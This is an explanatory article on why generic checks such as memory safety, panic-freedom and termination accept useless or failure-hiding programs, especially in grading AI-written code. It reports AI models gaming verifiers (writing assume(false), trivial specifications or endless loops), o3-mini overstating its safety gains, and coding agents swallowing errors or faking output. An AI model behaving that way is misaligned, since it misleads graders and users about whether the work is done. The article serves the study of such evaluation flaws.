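# Crash-free but useless programs in the grading of AI-written code

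## What memory-safety, panic-freedom and termination checks examine

A crash-free but useless program never corrupts memory, never aborts and always finishes, but it does not do the job someone wanted. Such programs matter in grading code written by large language models (LLMs). A grader is a fixed procedure that takes a submitted program and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Researchers use graders to compare models and to reward them during training, and software teams use them to decide whether to accept a generated change.

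Generic checks examine a program for memory safety, panic-freedom (no input makes it abort) and termination (it always finishes). Checking these properties does not require knowing what the program is for, so it can be done on AI-written code, which often has no statement of its task precise enough for a machine to apply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Model Checking* that coding assistants now generate large amounts of operating-system and compiler code, that the developers who deploy it rarely understand every function, and that writing specifications by hand is infeasible at this scale.

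These checks appeal to graders largely because one set-up serves any number of programs and a machine can run it unattended. In the campaign to verify Rust's standard library, Kani, a tool that verifies Rust programs, works through 16,748 automatically generated harnesses in 69 minutes (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, *Kani*, 2026). Each harness is a small program that calls a piece of library code on arbitrary inputs.

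A generic check also means the grader doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of its work. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) studied LLMs that translate C programs into Rust, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini often overstated its safety improvements by a wide margin. Rust's compiler enforces memory safety everywhere except in passages that the programmer marks `unsafe`, so the study used the compiler as an independent check and counted the unsafe lines left in each translation. With GPT-4-Turbo, the count fell from 114 lines to 1 between the first and final translations of the utility `split`, and from 35 to 1 for `cat`. These are large gains in memory safety, but the count doesn't show whether the translated `cat` still prints a file.

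### The three properties

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory that it has no right to use. Two lines of C are enough to break the rule:

```c
int a[3] = {120, 35, 7};
int x = a[3];              /* the last element is a[2] */
```

C compilers generally accept code that accesses memory past the end of an array, and the program may carry on with whatever bytes are there. Definitions of memory safety differ slightly. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the rulebook of a yearly contest between software-verification tools, also requires that a program keep track of the memory it has allocated, so a leak counts as a violation. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), in which language models judge whether programs have such properties, leaves out reads of uninitialised memory. Two graders that both report "memory-safe" may therefore have checked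 different things.

Panic-freedom means that no input makes the program abort on an unhandled error. Rust programmers call such an abort a panic:

```rust
let line = "x5";
let cents: u64 = line.parse().unwrap();   // "x5" is not a number
```

Here `parse` tries to read the text as a number and returns either the number or an error, and `unwrap` takes out the number or panics if there is none. Arithmetic can also panic. *Panic freedom*, a tutorial from Cryspen, the company that develops the verification tool hax, uses a function that squares a `u8`, an integer type with a maximum of 255. The result of `square(16)` should be 256, which does not fit, so the program panics. Indexing beyond the end of an array also causes a panic in ordinary Rust, whereas in C it violates memory safety.

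Termination means that the program finishes on every allowed input. The following loop breaks it:

```rust
let (mut i, mut sum) = (0, 0);
while i < 3 { sum += i; }                 // i never increases
```

A program can have any of the three properties without the others. For example, the prompts in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* require the model to answer "OKAY" for a program without overflow errors even if the code has other problems. Checking the properties also poses different technical problems. In SV-COMP (2026), three different tools won the C categories for memory safety, absence of overflow and termination.

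### How tools look for violations

Sanitizers and fuzzers work by running the program. A sanitizer is a compiler feature that inserts extra checks, for instance around memory accesses, so that a bad access produces a report instead of going unnoticed. A fuzzer supplies the inputs. *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) describes the common kind, which mutates existing inputs at random and prioritizes those that drive the program down new paths. A crash found this way is real, but inputs the fuzzer never produced remain untested.

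A model checker such as Kani analyzes all inputs at once. It copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times, translates the resulting loop-free program into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a solver, which either finds an input that violates a property or establishes that none exists within the bound. If a loop can run for longer than the bound, an automatically inserted assertion fails, showing the developer that the result is inconclusive. A high bound can make checking slow. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor needs at most 93 passes on 64-bit numbers, but Delmas and colleagues found that checking it with a bound of 94 did not finish within an hour.

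Termination provers look for a quantity that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and cannot get smaller forever. Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025) applies this to Euclid's algorithm, where each pass replaces *b* with the remainder of *a* divided by *b*. That remainder is always smaller than *b* and never negative, so the loop must end. By default, hax attempts to prove both termination and the absence of panics. Its first attempt on this function failed because the default quantity is the constant 0, which never shrinks. The proof succeeded once the programmer specified *b* as the quantity. The same post reports that with a loop invariant (a condition that stays true on every pass), Kani covered all inputs quickly but no longer established termination.

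No method can decide termination for every program. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) stress in *Proving Program Termination* that a proof is still often possible for a particular program. A grader that only runs programs must rely on a time limit, which cannot distinguish a slow program from one that never ends.

Generic checks do require someone to decide which inputs to allow. The squaring function is panic-free if its callers may pass only numbers below 16, but not if they may pass any `u8`. Sun and colleagues discuss a helper function, adapted from the AI-generated project VibeOS, that reads four bytes from a buffer without checking that four bytes are there. In their example, every caller inside the program supplies enough bytes, but an outside caller could pass a shorter buffer and cause an illegal read. Whether the function counts as memory-safe therefore depends on which callers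 the grader considers. Excluding too many inputs is a worse error than allowing too many, because an assumption that excludes every input makes any proof succeed. For that reason, Delmas and colleagues advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as the code.

### Functional correctness and the implicit oracle

A program is functionally correct if it produces the outputs its task calls for. The generic checks do not examine this. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains that the absence of undefined behaviour (operations to which the language assigns no meaning) is sufficient for memory safety, but that full correctness also requires functional correctness, among other things. Tool builders often leave functional correctness out on purpose. In *KaPilot*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026) have LLMs extract requirements for unsafe Rust functions from the functions' documentation, and their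 first rule restricts each requirement to memory safety and runtime panics.

The squaring function shows that code can stop crashing and still give wrong answers. Rust has an alternative multiplication, `wrapping_mul`, which starts again from 0 when a result passes 255, so with it `square(16)` returns 0 instead of panicking. Cryspen's *Panic freedom* presents this as a false solution, since nobody would expect that answer from a function with that name. In a later step, it gives `square` a formal specification whose condition on the result is simply "true", which every possible result satisfies.

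Such errors also occur in serious software, such as Hifitime, a time-keeping library that flew on the Blue Ghost Mission 1 moon landing. Delmas and colleagues recount that its author first used Kani only to check for panics, with 11 harnesses, and that these exposed eight categories of bugs that 78 existing tests had missed, so generic checks are plainly worth running. When the Kani team later added statements about what the functions should return, they found that one function subtracted where it should have added, and so returned wrong values for negative durations longer than a century. The function did not crash, and one existing test expected the wrong value. The team reports six new bugs from this second phase and says panic checks could not have found any of them. That is clearly true of the sign error but seems too strong for the whole set, because at least two of the bugs were arithmetic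 overflows.

Gao and colleagues found the same limit in automatic program repair, where a tool proposes many small changes to a faulty program and keeps those that pass the tests. For a buffer overflow in the video library FFmpeg, they obtained 1,807 candidate patches and followed eight in detail. With three of the eight, the program crashed on new inputs. With the other five it did not crash on any of them, but only two of the five matched the developers' fix. The other three were wrong, and the tool could not discard them because it had no expected outputs to compare with.

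In software testing, what the tool did have is called an implicit oracle. A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and an implicit one relies on facts that hold for nearly all programs, such as the fact that a crash or a buffer overflow is almost always a fault. It needs neither a specification nor knowledge of the program's field. Fuzzing therefore works without expected outputs, since "do not crash" usually applies to every input, while a statement of the right answer usually covers only some. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on where oracles come from, mentions an exception in systems designed to find crashes, for which a crash may be the desired behaviour.

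Their definitions also make the limit exact. Let *a* be one run of a program, consisting of an input and the response to it. Let *G(a)* hold if the response is right, and *D(a)* if the oracle in use accepts it. The oracle is complete if it accepts every right response (*G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*) and sound if every response it accepts is right (*D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*). For most tasks a crash detector is close to complete, because a right response is seldom a crash. It is far from sound, because it accepts wrong answers such as `square(16) = 0`. Failing a generic check is therefore strong evidence against a program, but the check does not test whether the output is right.

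### One task in six versions

A small task makes the difference concrete. A Rust function receives lines of text, each of which should hold a whole number of cents, and must return their total, or an error if it cannot compute one. A correct version, V2, looks like this:

```rust
fn total(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        let cents = line.parse::<u64>()
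            .map_err(|_| format!("unreadable line: {line}"))?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(cents).ok_or("total too large")?;
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

The return type `Result<u64, String>` means the caller receives either a number or an error message. One question mark ends the function early and passes the error on if a line is unreadable, and the other does the same if the total exceeds the largest 64-bit number.

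V1, V4 and V5 change only a line or two of this code, while V3 and V6 replace the whole body. V1 calls `unwrap()` on the result of `parse`, as in the earlier example, so an unreadable line aborts the program. V3's body is just `Ok(0)`, so it never reads its input. V4 replaces an unreadable line with 0 and continues. V5 leaves the loop at the first unreadable line and returns the sum so far as though it were the total. V6 returns an error for every input. V1, V4 and V5 handle overflow as V2 does.

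| Version | Output on (120, 35, 7) | Output on (120, x5, 7) | Generic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 162 | error | |
| V1: aborts on an unreadable line | 162 | aborts | fails |
| V2: correct | 162 | error | passes |
| V3: returns 0 at once | 0 | 0 | passes |
| V4: counts an unreadable line as 0 | 162 | 127 | passes |
| V5: stops at an unreadable line | 162 | 120 | passes |
| V6: always returns an error | error | error | passes |

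None of the six contains `unsafe` code, so the compiler has already checked memory safety. All of them terminate, because the only loop goes through a finite list once. Only V1 can panic, and a fuzzer would discover this almost immediately, since most random text is not a number.

V3 passes because it performs no operation that could go wrong. V4 and V5 are harder to spot than V3 because they return the correct total on readable input. V6 gives the right response to the second list only because it gives the same response to every list. V1 is the only version that a generic grader rejects, yet it never returns a wrong total. It returns the right one, reports an overflow, or stops. The same grader accepts V4, which returns 127 for a list whose true total can't be determined.

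## Why a program that does nothing passes all three checks

V3, the version of `total` whose body is only `Ok(0)`, passes the generic checks because of the kinds of properties they examine. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Memory safety and panic-freedom are safety properties because they rule out illegal memory accesses and aborts. Termination is a liveness property because it requires the program to reach its end.

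Lamport's first example shows how easy it can be to satisfy a safety property. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most *b*, and another takes them out. Lamport proves that the number of messages in the buffer, *n*, is always between 0 and *b*, so the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. He does this by showing that the statement is true at the start, when *n* is 0, and that no step of either process can make it false. If neither process ever takes a step, *n* stays at 0 and the statement stays true, but no message gets through.

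### Cutting a run short

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the two kinds exact definitions. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and if the program ends, they repeat its last state forever. A property *P* is a set of such runs. It is a safety property if every run outside *P* goes wrong at some definite point:

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ *P*

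Here σᵢ is the first *i* states of the run. Once those states have occurred, nothing that follows can undo the violation. Illegal writes and aborts are both violations of this kind.

The case for the do-nothing program then takes four steps:

1. A run that violates memory safety or panic-freedom does so at a particular moment, when the program touches memory it has no right to use or aborts.
2. Suppose the program returns just before that moment. Everything it did up to then was harmless, and an ordinary return neither touches forbidden memory nor aborts. The shortened run therefore contains no violation.
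3. The return can come earlier still, at the very first line. The function then does nothing on any input, so no input can lead it to a violation.
4. Returning ends the run, so the function also terminates.

The function then only needs a value to return. Most types have one that takes no work to make, such as 0 for a number, the empty string, the empty list, or `None` for an optional value. A function body that returns that value passes the checks on every task whose answer has that type. Exceptions are rare in practice. One is a Rust function that takes a single value of an unknown type `T` and must return a `T`. Without `unsafe` code, it can only return the value it received, so its type alone determines its behaviour.

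Step 2 relies on more than the definition of safety. Lamport also classes partial correctness as a safety property, as do Alpern and Schneider, and its bad event is ending with a wrong result. An early return can violate it: on the list (120, 35, 7), `Ok(0)` ends with 0 where the task calls for 162. So a do-nothing program doesn't satisfy every safety property, but it does satisfy those for which returning is never the bad event, including memory safety and panic-freedom as Rust defines them.

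### A verdict that ignores the task

A generic check examines only the program, so it gives the same verdict whichever task the program was supposed to solve. For example, a second task might have the same input and return types as `total` but require the largest amount in the list, or an error if a line is unreadable. V2, the correct solution to the first task, also passes as a solution to the second, even though it returns 162 instead of 120.

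Suppose a benchmark contains 50 tasks with this signature, and a model solves all of them, scoring 50 out of 50. Shuffling the 50 programs so that each is submitted for the wrong task also scores 50, and so does submitting `Ok(0)` for every task. Because all three sets of answers get the same result, the score is a poor basis for comparing how well models do what people ask.

The allowed inputs depend on the task, so the shuffling argument holds only for tasks that share both a type and a set of allowed inputs. This condition is unnecessary for `Ok(0)`, which ignores its input.

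### The postcondition "true" and the endless loop

The same point appears earlier in the logic of program proofs. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation *P*{*Q*}*R*, which means that if the precondition *P* is true before program *Q* starts, then the postcondition *R* is true when *Q* completes. One of Hoare's rules lets anyone who has proved *P*{*Q*}*R* replace *R* with any statement that follows from it. The statement "true" follows from every statement, so it is the weakest possible postcondition, and any program that ends meets it.

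Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, so he read his notation as describing the results "provided that the program successfully terminates". He had in mind obstacles such as endless loops, numbers outside the machine's range, and running out of storage or time. The generic checks roughly test whether the program terminates successfully, but their condition on the results is "true", so they accept any result.

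People who build benchmarks for verified code treat the postcondition `ensures true` as a way to cheat. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) give LLMs a formal specification and ask for a program with a machine-checkable proof. They used an LLM to translate many of the specifications between verification languages, and a second LLM to compare each translation with its source. The comparison was meant to catch, among other things, complex postconditions that had become `ensures true` and function bodies that had become default values. They also stopped the models from editing the specifications during the experiments, since a model could otherwise write `ensures true` and have nothing left to prove.

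A postcondition on its own has a trivial solution too, at the other extreme. In Lamport's wording, a partially correct program cannot stop without producing the correct output. A program that never stops satisfies this for every task:

```rust
fn total(_lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    loop {}
}
```

Hoare's own rules prove it in three lines. His rule for loops covers `while B do S`. If the loop body *S* keeps a statement *P* true whenever *P* and *B* hold beforehand, then after the loop *P* is true and *B* is false. Let *B* and *P* both be "true", and let *S* be the idle assignment `x := x`:

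```
1.  true {x := x} true                                   assignment
2.  true {while true do x := x} (not true) and true      loop rule, from 1
3.  true {while true do x := x} R                        from 2, for any R
```

The postcondition in line 2 is a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction. *R* can therefore be any statement, such as "the result is the right total" or "the result is wrong". The proof is valid because the program never reaches the point where *R* would have to hold.

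| Requirement | `Ok(0)` | `loop {}` |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | met | met |
| Panic-freedom | met | met |
| Termination | met | not met |
| Any total it returns is right | not met | met |

Requiring a program to terminate and produce the right total rules out both programs. Alpern and Schneider call this combination total correctness, and prove that every property is likewise the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The programs it rules out depend on the postcondition, and even a postcondition stronger than "true" may accept a program that always gives the same answer.

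Endless loops are a practical concern for graders that use proofs. Kani's bounded check reports an endless loop as inconclusive, but a loop invariant removes the bound and, with it, this safeguard. A grader could then pass `loop {}` unless it also requires a quantity that shrinks with each iteration, like the one Delmas and colleagues supply in their contract for Euclid's algorithm.

An LLM that must satisfy a verifier can find both kinds of trivial solution. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had a model translate programs from the verification language Dafny into Verus, a verifier for Rust, and reused accepted translations as examples in later rounds. When they removed the filters that discard suspicious translations and ran the system on 100 programs, the model first learned to write `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept anything. After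 they blocked that, it used trivial specifications and rarer debugging statements, including one that allows infinite loops.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a later paper on training a model to write Verus proofs, bans such loops under a "No Infinite Loops" rule in its anti-cheating policies. The ban is especially important because the study's most generous measure counts a task as solved if any one of 600 attempts passes the verifier. With that many attempts, even a loophole that a model rarely finds could inflate the score.

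### Where doing less causes a failure

The argument from cutting a run short has limits, and the most common one concerns cleaning up. A function that returns at its first line has acquired nothing, but one that returns halfway may leave things undone:

```c
int save(const char *text) {
    char *copy = malloc(strlen(text) + 1);   /* reserve memory */
    pthread_mutex_lock(&file_lock);          /* keep other threads out */
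    return 0;                                /* nothing saved */
}
```

The program loses its only pointer to the reserved memory, which SV-COMP's rules count as a memory-safety violation. It also never releases the lock, so any other thread that tries to acquire it waits forever. A termination checker would miss this if it examined only `save`, but might catch it if it examined the whole program. Returning can be the bad event for leaks and held locks, as it can for partial correctness, so step 2 fails. Rust normally frees memory and releases locks when a function returns, so the same shortcut is less likely to be caught in Rust.

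Deleting code is also different from stopping early. This C function returns −1 when the caller asks for an element that does not exist:

```c
int read_at(const int *a, size_t n, size_t i) {
    if (i >= n) return -1;
    return a[i];
}
```

The second line is a bounds check that returns early. Without it, the function reads past the end of the array whenever `i` is too large. A model that removes such checks to simplify a function can therefore fail a generic check, as could the VibeOS helper that reads four bytes without first making sure they are there.

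A do-nothing function can also crash the code that calls it. Firecracker, which runs the virtual machines behind AWS Lambda, uses a greatest common divisor function to simplify a ratio in its rate limiter. Delmas and colleagues prove that the function's result is always positive, and their check of the calling code relies on this. A replacement that always returned 0 would pass the generic checks on its own, but the caller could panic when it divided by that 0. A replacement that always returned 1 would avoid the panic and leave every ratio unchanged. Checking the whole program therefore rules out some constants but doesn't require the function to compute a divisor.

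Termination requires only that a program stop, but other liveness properties are harder to satisfy by doing nothing. Servers and operating systems are not supposed to stop, so they need different liveness properties. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, describe a liveness property as a requirement that a program eventually reach some desirable state. For a server, that could be a state in which it has answered a given request. Alpern and Schneider call the requirement that every request eventually receives service "guaranteed service". A server that exits immediately, or waits forever without replying, fails it.

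But this requirement has loopholes too. It requires an answer only when a request arrives, so a server that does nothing passes if the grader never sends a request. And if the requirement doesn't specify the content of the answer, a server can pass by sending everyone the same empty reply.

### What a pass rules out

A pass is still some evidence that a program is right. If the checker covers every allowed input, a pass rules out exactly those programs that make an illegal memory access, abort, or run forever on at least one such input. Of the six versions of `total`, it rules out only V1. This is worth knowing about any software that handles input from strangers, whatever its purpose, because attackers exploit memory errors.

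Which faults count depends on the tool. By default, Delmas and colleagues' Kani checks for invalid pointers, arithmetic overflow, division by zero, out-of-bounds indexing and `unwrap()` on a missing value, among others. Its check for reads of uninitialised memory is optional because it slows the solver down, so a program can pass with default settings and still have that fault.

How much a pass says about correctness depends on how the wrong programs fail. Let *q* be the share of correct programs among those submitted, and *w* the share of wrong programs that pass. If every correct program passes, the share of correct programs among those that pass is

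*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*)

Suppose half of the submissions are correct. If only a tenth of the wrong ones pass, because most of them crash, the share of correct programs rises from 50% to about 91%. If nine tenths of the wrong ones pass, it rises to about 53%, and if all of them pass, it stays at 50%. The six versions are close to the bad end of this range, with one in six correct before the checks and one in five after.

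*w* is not fixed. Programmers who make honest mistakes often produce code that crashes, so a pass may be good evidence that their code is correct. Training that rewards a model for passing favors turning crashes into early returns, which raises *w* without making any more programs correct. Aggarwal and colleagues observed a similar drift, although there the loophole disabled the proof rather than the program. Without filters, a single program with `assume(false)` entered the pool of examples, and the model soon wrote the statement into all its programs. The number of accepted translations still looked good while the number of correct ones levelled off.

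## How code hides a failure instead of crashing

Turning a crash into a pass can take a single edit to one line. V1, the version of `total` that aborts on an unreadable line, differs from V4 only here:

```rust
let cents = line.parse::<u64>().unwrap();       // V1: panics on "x5"
let cents = line.parse::<u64>().unwrap_or(0);   // V4: counts "x5" as 0
```

When a panic-freedom checker flags the `unwrap()` in V1, the writer, human or model, has to remove the panic. The V4 edit compiles immediately and removes the warning. V2 takes more work because replacing `unwrap()` with `?` is not enough to make the code compile. `parse` produces its own error type while `total` must return errors as text, so the writer also has to convert the error. `total` is an easy case, since its return type already allows an error. If it returned a plain `u64`, reporting an unreadable line would mean changing the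 return type and then every function that calls `total`.

A generic grader gives V2 and V4 the same verdict, so the grade doesn't reward that extra work. Tests on readable lines don't reward it either, since V4 passes those too. A writer who makes the easiest edit that removes each complaint will arrive at V4 without intending to deceive.

### The forms it takes

An early return on an awkward input is about as simple:

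```rust
fn middle(sorted: &[u64]) -> u64 {
    if sorted.is_empty() { return 0; }
    sorted[sorted.len() / 2]
}
```

Without the first line, an empty list would cause a panic. With it, the function is panic-free, but a caller who receives 0 can't tell an empty list from one whose middle amount is 0. Termination checks invite the same move:

```python
def wait_for(job):
    for _ in range(100):
        if job.done():
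            return
        time.sleep(1)
```

A loop that waits for a job to finish may wait forever. If the loop instead gives up after 100 tries and returns exactly as it does when the job has finished, the caller goes on to read results that may not be there.

Languages such as Python signal errors with exceptions. An exception passes from a function to its caller, and on upwards, until some code catches it. If none does, the program aborts. Code can therefore meet Python's equivalent of panic-freedom by catching every exception and discarding it. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, a framework for auditing AI-written code for concealed failures, gives a listing much like this one:

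```python
def save_payment(payment):
    try:
        database.insert(payment)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("insert failed")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

The caller receives "ok" whether or not the payment reached the database, and the warning goes to a log that the calling code never reads. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, describes a journal app that also hid a failure from its user. When a request for an AI-written summary failed, the code recorded the error in the browser's developer console, and the screen stayed on "Generating…".

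A default value in place of a failed lookup does more damage, because it looks like data:

```python
def amount_owed(customer):
    try:
        rows = database.query(
            "SELECT cents FROM debts WHERE customer = ?", customer)
        return rows[0]
    except Exception:
        log.warning("query failed, using 0")
        return 0
```

If a function that looks up a customer's debt returns 0 whenever an exception occurs, a result of 0 may mean that the customer owes nothing, that the customer has no entry, that the connection dropped, or that the programmer misspelled the table's name. In the last case, every customer appears to owe nothing, and a program that adds up the debts reports 0 without an error. An uncaught exception would have exposed the misspelling the first time anyone ran the code.

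Arithmetic offers a similar escape, because a program can clamp a number to the nearest value that is allowed:

```rust
sum = sum.saturating_add(cents);               // stops at the largest u64
let price = prices[i.min(prices.len() - 1)];   // past the end: takes the last
```

The first line cannot overflow, but if the true total is too large, the caller receives 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 cents as the sum. The second line keeps the index inside any non-empty list, which satisfies panic-freedom in Rust and would satisfy memory safety in C. But a caller who asks for the twelfth price in a list of ten gets the tenth.

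Some languages hide overflow by default. Ordinary addition in Rust panics on overflow in debug builds, which programmers use during development, but wraps around in release builds unless configured otherwise. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026), a blog post about a study of 86,726 errors in LLM-written code, reports that numeric overflow made up 44.0% of runtime errors in Rust and between 4.0% and 5.6% in C, C++ and Java. The post attributes Rust's high share to the debug panics. The same faulty sum could therefore fail when a grader runs it in Rust's debug mode and pass when a grader runs it in C.

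A guard can also sit where the crash appeared and leave its cause alone:

```c
int first_byte(const struct packet *p) {
    if (p->data == NULL) return 0;   /* the crash used to happen here */
    return p->data[0];
}
```

Suppose `data` is NULL because the function that reads packets skips large ones. A guard that returns 0 when `data` is NULL prevents the illegal read, so the guarded function no longer breaks memory safety on those packets. But the packets are still unread, and callers now treat 0 as the first byte of each.

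Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes two patches for a bug in PHP. One repairs the logic as PHP's maintainers did. The other raises an error whenever the input looks unusual, which stops the crash but also breaks calls that PHP should handle. In the evaluation that the article covers, a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' own tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that tells coding agents to check inputs at the point of entry instead of scattering guards through the code, and then to confirm that valid inputs still work, since a guard that rejects a valid input is a new bug.

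Where a whole feature crashes, a writer can remove it:

```rust
fn export(report: &Report, format: Format) -> Vec<u8> {
    match format {
        Format::Csv => to_csv(report),
        Format::Pdf => Vec::new(),   // was to_pdf(report), which panicked
    }
}
```

Deleting the code that caused the panic stops the panic, but a user who asks for a PDF now gets a zero-byte file. A grader that relies on a security scanner also rewards the deletion, because deleted code contains no vulnerabilities.

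Finally, the code can make something up. In another of DAPLab's examples, the coding agent needed a key for an outside AI service, and it put in a placeholder instead of asking the user for a real one. Every call failed, and the app then displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day…". In Python, such code might look like this:

```python
def summarize(entry):
    try:
        return ai_service.summary(entry, key="YOUR_API_KEY")
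    except Exception:
        return "Today was a good day..."
```

This function never crashes, but it doesn't do its job. It is harder to spot than `Ok(0)` because its fixed answer is plausible. Someone who tried the button once, after a pleasant day, might well conclude that it worked.

### When carrying on is the right design

Some programs should keep running after an error. A video player that loses part of a frame can repeat the previous frame, which most viewers would prefer to a player that quits. Engineers call this kind of planned behaviour graceful degradation.

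Martin Rinard and colleagues went further in 2004 with failure-oblivious computing, which handles errors that nobody planned for. Their C compiler added checks to memory accesses. If a program tried to write outside its memory, the added code dropped the write. If the program tried to read there, the code made up a value. In both cases the program kept running. The made-up values varied, because a loop waiting for a particular value might never end if it kept getting the same wrong one. Programs such as the web server Apache and the mail server Sendmail kept serving legitimate users after attacks that exploited their memory errors.

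Continuing with a made-up value instead of crashing is easier to justify when the error doesn't spread far. A server handles each request largely on its own, so a made-up byte usually spoils one request, while a crash interrupts everyone. The case is much weaker for code whose results accumulate. If `amount_owed` returns a made-up 0, that figure passes into invoices and totals, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them are wrong.

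What separates a planned default from a swallowed error is whether the task specifies the default and whether the caller can tell it from a real result. If the task for `total` said to count unreadable lines as 0, V4 would be correct and V2 wrong, with no change to either program. Where the task does not cover the case, a function can still leave the decision to its caller:

```rust
/// Returns the total of the readable lines and the number of lines skipped.
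fn total_readable(lines: &[&str]) -> (u64, usize)
```

On (120, x5, 7), this function returns 127 and 1, while V4 returns only 127. The 1 shows the caller that a line is missing from the total, so the caller can decide whether to accept it.

A default can follow the program's specification without telling the caller that something failed. A video player that repeats a picture follows its specification, even though the viewer may never notice the repeat. Failure-oblivious computing neither follows a specification nor tells the caller, and its defence is that the alternative was worse. A program that tells the caller about failures can still be useless, as V6 is, because it does nothing but report errors.

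The same prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* allows an agent to raise a specific error, return a documented sentinel (a special value reserved for signalling failure), clamp, or do nothing, provided the agent chooses deliberately, based on the specification and the project's conventions. Clamping and doing nothing are both in the catalogue above, but whether they are faults depends on the task.

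### What lint rules detect and miss

A lint rule is a pattern that a tool looks for in source code without running it. Rules for swallowed errors usually look at the handler, the block of code that runs when a program catches an exception. In Java, PMD's EmptyCatchBlock rule flags empty handlers. In Python, Pylint flags handlers that catch every kind of exception, because they may also catch errors the programmer didn't anticipate.

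| Python code | Rule against empty handlers | Rule against broad handlers |
|---|---|---|
| `except: pass` | flags it | flags it |
| `except Exception: return 0` | misses it | flags it |
| `except ValueError: return 0` | misses it | misses it |
| `debts.get(customer, 0)` | misses it | misses it |

The code in the last row returns 0 when the customer is not in the dictionary `debts`. It has no handler, so neither rule applies. Rust has the same gap. The compiler warns when code ignores a `Result`, but `unwrap_or(0)` uses the result, so V4 compiles without a warning. V5's early exit, the clamped index and the missing PDF export go undetected for similar reasons.

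The rules also flag code that is fine. A program that deletes a temporary file may reasonably ignore the error raised when the file is already gone. A server may catch every error at its outermost level so that one bad request does not stop the others.

An agent can satisfy a rule against over-broad exception handlers without improving the code. One task in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software-engineering agents, asks the agent to resolve a list of Pylint complaints, which may include such handlers, while preserving what the code does. If a parsing function catches every exception and returns 0, changing `except Exception` to `except ValueError` resolves the complaint, but the function still returns 0 for unreadable text.

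Parris's own scanner looks for more problems. Its 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, cover functions that return success after a critical failure and functions whose `None` may mean either "nothing found" or "the search failed". Parris concedes that some of the code the scanner flags behaves that way on purpose.

Parris also tried a language model, MiniMax-M2, as the reviewer. The scanner reported seven failed checks on one file and eight on another, and the model passed both files on all of those checks. On a third file, the scanner reported seven failed checks and the model failed the file on five of them. Parris takes this as a sign that language models overlook concealed failures when they review code as well as when they write it. But he reports no independent judgement of which findings were real defects, so some of the disagreement may come from a scanner that flags too much.

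### How common it is in AI-written code

DAPLab sorted hundreds of failures from its applications into nine patterns, including error handling. It found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling users about them. DAPLab ran the tests up to November 2025, on tools that included Cursor, Replit and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. The tests show that agents did this in ordinary app building, but DAPLab gives no count for each pattern and did not compare the agents with human programmers.

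For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) with identifiable traces of any of five AI assistants, and ran lint tools on the code before and after each commit. Over-broad exception handling was the most frequent problem the assistants introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the problems in Python. In one case, which was fixed within hours, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a JSON file in `except: pass` in ArchiveBox, a popular web-archiving tool, so that any failure to read the file went unnoticed.

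That is roughly one broad handler for every seven commits, but the handlers cluster, since only 9.1% of commits introduced any problem. The count is an imperfect measure of swallowed errors because, as the table shows, the rule misses narrow handlers that return a default and catches some handlers that have good reason to be broad. Two of the researchers checked a sample of findings of all kinds and confirmed about 86% as real problems. The study has no human baseline. The assistants also removed slightly more code smells, the category that includes broad handlers, than they added.

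Parris compared 955 files from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by AI agents with 955 files from human pull requests, matched by language and size. The check for suppressed exceptions flagged the AI files 263 times and the human files 185 times. Across all checks, the AI files averaged 0.435 findings that the scanner rated as severe, compared with 0.242 for the human files. The AI files had more severe findings in each of the three languages, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

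The AI and human files had similar numbers of failures on the other checks, with 33 and 35 for scattered fallbacks and 30 and 32 for ambiguous return values. The excess in the AI files was therefore in catching and suppressing exceptions, and the scanner found no sign that AI agents fall back on default values more than people do. Parris, the sole author, designed the scanner and derived its checks from the theory he was testing. He did not match the files by type of software, and code that communicates over networks needs more error handling than code that does arithmetic. Totals like these can also depend on very few files. In his earlier pilot, one human-written TypeScript file accounted for 22 of the 32 severe findings in its group.

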